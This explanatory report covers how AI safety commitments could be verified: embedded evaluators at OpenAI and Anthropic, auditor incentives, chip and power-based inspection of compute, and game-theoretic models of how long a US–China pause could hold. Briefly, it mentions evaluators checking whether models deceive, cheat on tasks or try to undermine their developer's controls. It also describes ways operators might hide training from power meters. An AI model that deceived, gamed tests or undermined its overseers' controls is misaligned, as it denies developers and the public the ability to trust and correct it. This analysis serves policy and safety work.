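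- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

None of these tasks involves comparing the dates of reviews with the dates of first use. Apollo comes closest because it will study internal use, but there it will examine whether models have tried to undermine their developer's controls.

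Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests, records of earlier runs and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

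| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Risk assessments, starting with the pace of AI research | A separate question for each assessor |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
| **Payment** | None, but free use of models | None for METR or Transluce |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove confidential details | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, in Apollo's case |
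| **Delay** | METR published a week after its stay ended | OpenAI gets time to fix faults first |
| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

The last restriction is a particular problem for the example promise. Suppose OpenAI put a research prototype to work before reviewing it and never released it. If Transluce discovered the breach, it could tell the board committee, which receives its full findings, but not the public or a rival.

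Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer remarked that "we'd been using it for weeks by then," Apollo could investigate the remark but couldn't yet report it as a finding. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. That right is useful, but a disclosed refusal would tell readers more if companies rarely refused. When a company routinely withholds most of the evidence, readers can't infer from one more refusal what it is withholding.

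The delays also add up. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay at OpenAI by a team of six. If Apollo noticed a breach in the first week but reported it only at the end, the public would hear about it nearly four months later, and later still if OpenAI asked for time to fix the fault.

### Is this employee-like access?

At OpenAI, it isn't, as Transluce says in its announcement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's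 technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. After OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff, he called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

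The critics are right about the promise, but an agreement does not always need broad access. An evaluator who could read only the logs of approvals and first use would be better placed to check the promise in the worked example than one with broad access but no specific question to answer. With narrow access, however, the company decides what the evaluator sees and can leave out records that would embarrass it. Broad access makes that harder, as do conversations with employees, who may mention a model that appears in neither log.

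### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

Auditors who depend on the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. A company that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid one known for finding faults, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one long before anyone learns which was right.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In a field experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories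 then cut their pollution.

Rechecking works well for pollution because a second person can measure the same chimney. Whether a model is "safe enough" is much more a matter of opinion. The two dates in the example promise are easier to recheck, which is another argument for terms of that kind.

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though it uses the access and free tokens that companies supply. Anthropic pays Accenture, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Goodfire's position is more delicate because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down.

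An evaluator can depend on a company for more than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that its team is too small, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

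The point about authority is hard to dispute, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. The suspicion that METR is lenient has less support. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too crude. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn. But METR is one of very few groups able to do this work, and Anthropic wants to benefit from its reputation. An unknown auditor with many competitors would probably find it harder to publish such a review.

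### Paying auditors for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how to pay such checkers in a "regulatory market", where a government sets safety targets and AI companies hire private regulators to check that the companies meet them. The companies are in a race like the one described earlier, and can act safely or unsafely. The regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of detecting unsafe conduct. Companies and regulators both tend to copy whatever has earned others the most.

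In the model, the government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. A vigilant incentive rewards the regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct it should have detected. Bounties tend to fail because companies learn to behave well under a strict regulator, who then has nothing to catch. The strict regulator has paid for better methods but earns no reward, so lax regulators spread. Vigilant incentives can avoid this because a regulator keeps its reward when its strictness prevents unsafe conduct.

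In a made-up example, a careful auditor spends 1 unit on its work, while a lax one spends nothing and catches 20% of breaches. Companies know which kind they have, so they comply under a careful auditor and cheat under a lax one. Half of the breaches an auditor misses are discovered later.

| How the auditor earns 5 | Careful auditor gets | Lax auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| **By catching a breach** | −1 | 1 |
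| **Always, unless a missed breach comes to light** | 4 | 3 |

Under the bounty, the lax auditor does better because only its clients cheat. Under the vigilant incentive, the careful auditor does better, but with these numbers only if more than 25% of missed breaches come to light. Below that share, an auditor can take the fee and ignore breaches, usually without being caught.

Whistleblowers and incident reports matter even when a company has an auditor, because they can show that the auditor missed something. Someone also has to hold the money and decide when an auditor should have noticed a problem. Bova and colleagues give this job to a government. Companies that wanted an agreement without government involvement could pay into a common fund controlled by an independent body, which could also assign the auditors.

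### What a rival gets to see

The arrangements of autumn 2026, like the audits promised in the White House accord, are each between one company and its evaluators, and they give rivals no right to the findings. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it is withholding the evidence specifically from rivals.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the METR report in late November. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

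Anthropic's reluctance is reasonable, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace might do the same, which would defeat the purpose of an agreement to slow down. Under METR's own rules against leaks, only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). These rules make it safer for METR to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but they also mean that METR cannot simply tell one company what it saw at the other.

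For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed several rival companies together without revealing their secrets to each other. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, then a public one that included non-public information only if the company had agreed to disclose it. This is only a partial solution, because a company that can approve each disclosure can also hold back evidence that it has broken a promise.

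An agreement could remove that discretion by fixing the questions in advance. Every party would admit an evaluator from an approved list, who would answer each question with "kept", "broken" or "could not check" and share the answers with all the parties. The company could still keep the supporting evidence confidential, but not the answers. The third answer is essential because a company could otherwise refuse access to its logs and have the evaluator's silence taken as approval.

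For the promise used as an example here, an answer of "kept" or "broken" would reveal almost nothing of commercial value. It would show whether the safety team had approved every model before anyone used it, but not what the models could do or how the company had trained them. A limit on the rate of progress is harder to check without helping rivals. Even from a bare "kept", they would learn that the company was moving no faster than the limit, and from "broken" they would learn that it was pulling ahead.

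## Checking compliance between countries

Rival governments need checks that work even if the other side is determined to cheat. A state can order its chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers to tell inspectors the same false story. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that computer security usually relies on trusting at least one of these companies. An American inspector in China could trust none of them, nor could a Chinese inspector in the United States. The treaty Scher and colleagues drafted for the two countries relies on verification because the countries don't trust each other.

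Most proposals would check compliance by monitoring compute, because a large training run needs thousands of advanced, specialised AI chips. Training also takes data, algorithms, skilled people and electricity, but these are harder to monitor. Data and algorithms fit on a portable drive, engineers can do other work, and electricity has many other uses.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They think a factory for such chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret.

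Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One party declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and says they only run finished models for customers. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, the site could break the limit in 145 days of training.

### Declaring and counting the chips

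The declaration states the chips' owner, location, number and use. Governments may worry that an enemy would use a list of data centres to choose targets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, as Baker described in a 2023 study of arms control.

Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If 200 of the 20,000 were missing or fake, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

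Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must have come from within 300 kilometres. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

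A correct count proves that the declared chips are where the state says they are, but it doesn't show how they have been used or whether the state has others.

### Finding out what the chips did

An inspector can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by looking at it. One solution is for the operator to log which models it ran, with their inputs and outputs, so that the inspector can check a random selection by rerunning it on trusted chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme of this kind for training runs, in which the chips also recorded their own activity.

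An honest operator's results may differ slightly from the inspector's. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest operator could exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might be able to fake results without doing the computation, so inspectors would need further tests.

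Repeating the work requires access to models and data that the operator wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help to guard. The inspectors supply and run the computers, so they know that the results are genuine. The operator controls the surrounding room and lets out only a short answer, such as "match" or "no match", so it knows that nobody has taken its model. Inspectors could also use the cluster to run safety tests on the declared model.

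These checks cover only the work in the log, and the operator may have done other work. Inspectors can estimate how much computing the logged work required and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose they can account for all but 10% of the site's capacity. The missing tenth would take about four years to exceed the training limit, so one such site isn't much of a worry, but ten of them working together could exceed it in 145 days.

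Power meters can help close this gap. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Running models for customers doesn't produce this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a building's power supply, outside the operator's control. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings.

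Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, an operator using this method also needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to train a model to the same standard.

The meter detects training only by its rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. Even ordinary work for customers caused a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods, which would be about three a day at an honest site. Judging a whole day at once reduced the rate to 0.1% of days, but 1,000 honest sites would still produce about one false alarm a day. An alarm therefore justifies questions and closer inspection but doesn't prove a breach.

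Sensors closer to the chips show more clearly what the chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study in which a probe on a chip's power cable distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another, the chips' own activity counters were 98.2% accurate, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work.

### Looking for undeclared sites

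Even perfect inspection of the declared site would miss a forbidden model that the state was training somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail here first. They cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but the sites it identified hold only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could find many more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

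Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method works reliably for sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may fail for smaller ones. It should therefore detect a site like the one in the example, but might miss the same chips if they were spread over several smaller buildings.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. If every new chip went to a known site, inspectors would only have to find those sold before the agreement began. But many of those are already missing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls, which is enough for 22 sites of 20,000 chips each. If China joined an agreement, it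 could help inspectors look for these chips, but they would have to rely on it to declare most of them.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. Three are technical and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Chips keep signed records of what they compute | Attackers can probably defeat today's features |
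| **Network taps** | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment |
| **Analog sensors** | Meters record power use and other physical signs | They give only a rough picture |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff see some of their employer's declarations and can report false ones | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
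| **Intelligence agencies** | States use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Once fully developed, each of the six layers could check a state's compliance on its own. If each had a 50% chance of catching a breach, and they failed independently, the chance that all six would miss it would be under 2%. In practice, they wouldn't be fully independent. For example, a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

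The layers also protect each other. Sensors can be added to insecure chips already in use. Anyone trying to sabotage a new chip's security features would need help from designers or factory workers, any of whom might reveal the plan. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several people's approval and leaves written records.

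Developing AI involves many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. But this safeguard will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

Extra layers of verification help little if they all cover the same route to cheating, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting secret training at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site. The state will build a hidden site and have a 70% chance of avoiding detection.

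Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and international relations. They asked the experts to look for mistakes and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions, so the interviews were more like a review than a poll on whether verification would work. Several of the security experts said the scenario differed from the threats they usually consider.

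The report concludes that whistleblower programmes and the other methods based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. These include confirming that a finished chip matches its published design and detecting data made to fool an inspector who repeats the work. In early 2025, most of the problems on the list were receiving little or no attention.

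Other estimates are similar. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they studied needed years of research, although inspections could often be used instead. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judged that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These estimates assume that effort, so they don't predict when the tools will be ready.

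### Chips with built-in guarantees

Some chips already have features that could help with verification. Secure boot is meant to stop a chip from running unapproved system software, and confidential computing lets an outsider run an agreed test on a secret model without seeing the model. But these features have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Faults built into the hardware usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

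A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors the AI chip. Both sit in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could report what the chip was doing or block work that the agreement forbids. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

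Rival governments would have to trust the same device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, suggests that the governments could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. If one side then used a secret weakness in its own processor, the other side's processor would detect it.

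Inspectors would also oversee the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every 1,000 at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. That is useful against secret training, which takes thousands of chips. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and the inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

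A device that can block forbidden work can also be abused. A government might fear that a rival would switch off its data centres during a crisis. The designers could require several countries to approve any shutdown, or build a version that reports breaches but cannot stop them. Countries would also have to register any powerful chips that lack the device, so that nobody could stockpile them for a secret site.

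### Comparison with nuclear inspection

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, with Soviet inspectors working at a factory in Utah and American inspectors at one in the Soviet Union (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). For nuclear material, a third party, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre at Uppsala University, expects an AI treaty to need a mixture of existing models. Rivals might trust a neutral agency with their secrets more readily than each other, but it would take time to set up and would lack a great power's intelligence services.

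Baker and colleagues built their scheme on the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. A verifier would check the known chips to see whether a country's declaration is correct, and search for hidden sites to see whether it is complete. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, which suggests that an AI agency would need their help too.

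The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly one per facility every five months. At that rate, the data centre in the example could finish a forbidden training run between visits, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on cameras, meters and stored records.

Nuclear material is also easier to account for than AI. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect from surfaces and analyse, while a finished computation leaves no trace unless someone records it. Anyone with access to a model can copy it in full, which is impossible with uranium. The computation needed to reach a given AI capability also falls every year as methods improve, whereas the amount of material needed for a bomb does not.

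The nuclear comparison is more encouraging about secrecy. Inspectors have worked for decades at some of the most sensitive nuclear sites in the world, with escorts from the host country and strict limits on what they could examine. Governments accepted these inspections because they thought the alternative was worse.

### Prototypes in 2026

By 2026, engineers were building some of the missing tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that an inspector can repeat parts of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Baker and colleagues wanted this sort of test, but the pilots cover only a few racks, far less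 than a national network of data centres.

Researchers have also begun to replace simulations with measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in an H200 GPU, including periods when training was hidden inside declared work for customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. This design would monitor the data centre's external connection instead of each chip, but it does not cover the search for undeclared sites.

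More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to compare verification methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They thought it was already practical to prove which version of a model was running. Confidential computing generally could not yet handle the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, had long been far too slow but were improving quickly. Many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use.

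*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes ways to check compliance with existing export controls, such as video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer. These would help the United States enforce its own rules while testing methods for a wider agreement. They would be a weaker test of whether rival governments can design a system together, because the United States alone writes the export rules.

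If countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down until better verification tools allowed the sites to reopen for permitted work, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A shutdown is much easier to check, because a site that draws almost no power cannot be training a large model. But it would also stop ordinary services for customers, so governments would be more reluctant to agree to it.

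### What inspectors cannot yet check

Better algorithms will make cheating easier even if inspection doesn't get any worse. Suppose, as before, that the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year. The table shows how many chips a state would need to do so in 145 days if the chips did not improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
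| **0** | 10<sup>26</sup> | 20,000 | 20 megawatts |
| **1** | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| **3** | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,500 | 2.5 megawatts |
| **5** | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 625 | 0.6 megawatts |

After a year, the site would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably find. After five, it would have fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to monitor. They therefore doubt that verification could keep a particular ability out of reach for ever. But it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others caught up. Limits on making chips could extend that time, at a high cost.

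Training can also be spread over many small sites. To limit this, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing declared chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of training adjustments might take up a terabyte. A connection that carries 10 megabytes a second could handle text for many customers, but would need about 28 hours to send those adjustments once. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data, and it doesn't cover undeclared chips.

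Protecting secrets is difficult even with a trusted cluster. A "yes" reveals little, but an inspector who gets an unclear result will want to see more, and each further answer could leak valuable information. The records might include medical data or classified intelligence. An AI agent could examine them and then have its memory wiped. In 2025, Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable enough to do this. Agents' ability is less of an obstacle now, but each government would still have to trust an agent that its rival might have influenced.

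Rules about safety procedures leave less physical evidence than limits on training. One earlier example was a promise that a safety team will review each model before anyone uses it. Chip records could show when the model first ran, and inspectors could repeat any tests the team had used. But the records could not show whether the team had looked for problems honestly, or whether a manager had told it to approve the model. Governments would need whistleblowers, interviews or foreign evaluators inside their laboratories to find that out, much like the evaluators that companies have begun to admit.

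Compliance is even harder to check for military AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Counting chips wouldn't verify compliance, because the same chip could run the software whether or not an officer had the final say.

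The US and Chinese governments have been discussing measures much less intrusive than inspections. In September, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the next day, China had not said whether it would accept. Such a system would depend on each country choosing to report its own accidents. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team with members from both countries, recommends further research and testing to find checks that both governments would accept.

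## How much monitoring is enough, and for how long

Inspectors can deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. Under the simplest rule of deterrence, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If the gain is 1, the penalty must exceed 2 when the chance of detection is 50%, 4 when it is 25%, and 10 when it is 10%.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies this rule, which it credits to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, to AI inspections. Inspectors don't have to make every secret computation physically impossible, because a state that cheats while staying in an agreement wants to avoid getting caught.

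Deterrence depends on how likely a government thinks it is to be caught. A penalty five times the gain from cheating deters a government that expects a 25% chance of detection, but not one that expects 10%. Someone must also still be able to impose the penalty. A government that secretly advances to gain a decisive lead, known as a breakout, could become too strong to punish, so inspectors have to detect the attempt before it succeeds.

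### Detection in time

Game theorists call the contest between an inspector and a possible cheat an inspection game. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, for models that cover the timeliness of inspections, deterrence and guaranteed detection.

Suppose a breakout takes five months and inspectors come every six months on known dates. A cheat who starts the day after a visit will finish before the next one. If the inspectors visit just as often on average, but at random times, they have a 57% chance of arriving during the breakout. The IAEA sets its deadlines for detecting diverted nuclear material by how quickly a state could make a weapon from it. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, but allows up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

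In AI, the time a breakout takes can change while an agreement is in force. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how it changes during a pause and how long two rival countries would find the pause worth keeping.

### How a follower catches up

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly resumed improving its AI, it would advance through its own research and through diffusion, which is picking up knowledge the leader had already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

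In a simplified version, the follower starts behind the leader by a gap *G*. Each month, its own research closes a constant amount *a* of the gap, and diffusion closes a share δ of what remains. The follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, a follower that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. It closes 41% of the gap in the first three months and only 12% in the last three.

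In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as its models improve and its compute grows. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The lead and the catch-up time are based on the estimates mentioned earlier from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind American ones. This is consistent with that lead but doesn't show how much China's progress depends on diffusion.

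The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival's breakout begins. For the leader in this model, it is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development.

### What the two countries will pay for

Gan gives each country the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both advance AI development. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country in a joint pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

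| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, inspectors find breakouts at random times, at an average rate of *m* per month, so their chance of finding one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. If they do, the other country restarts and both get a payoff of 1.0.

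Two limits determine whether the pause can hold:

- **Deterrence.** A successful breakout gains a country 0.7 over keeping the agreement, and detection costs it 2.2 compared with success. The chance of detection must therefore be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%, which requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. With a 12-month window, that is 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.
- **Participation.** Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month.

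Both limits can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

Deterring a breakout is much easier than reliably catching one. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take a rate of 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement therefore offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds or wants control more than its rival thinks.

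### Why the window shrinks

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A breakout that starts later therefore takes less time to make the same progress.

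| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of deterring a breakout through inspections passes 1.5 at month 18.9. Inspections could still deter one at month 24, but both countries would rather race than accept that cost. The visible gap between the two countries is the same as on the first day, so it is a poor guide to how much time they have.

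A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. Inspectors who need ten months to find a breakout are fast enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 the follower can overtake the leader in under nine months.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the main case | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
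| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower has as much compute as the leader** | Never |

Gan models a three-year pause. After month 31.8, near the end of the pause, a follower could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

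Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of a catastrophe during and after a three-year pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a fall of 32%. Applying the same percentage cut to the 10% risk of catastrophe used in the payoffs raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breaking the pause less tempting and protecting it more valuable, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

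Equal compute is the most worrying case. A follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and a pause would become possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

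If the countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day. How long the pause can hold then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it can't start if six months is enough.

### How far to trust the dates

The conclusion that the window shrinks is much better supported than any of the dates. It holds whatever the countries' payoffs, as long as compute keeps growing and the gap stays fixed. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stop shrinking.

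The dates depend on illustrative numbers Gan chose. Gan says no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 isn't based on a real inspection budget. The share of progress that comes from diffusion is calculated from the assumed lead and catch-up time, not measured.

The payoffs also reflect less danger than the scenario behind the rest of the model, where a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the pause can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a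 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries have less to gain from pausing, and the pause can hold only until month 0.1.

Gan derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes that a breakout by the leader would take 12 months to become decisive, regardless of the leader's compute. If that window also shrinks, the pause can hold only until month 12.4. The limit stays at month 18.9 if the leader must complete the full 18-month takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

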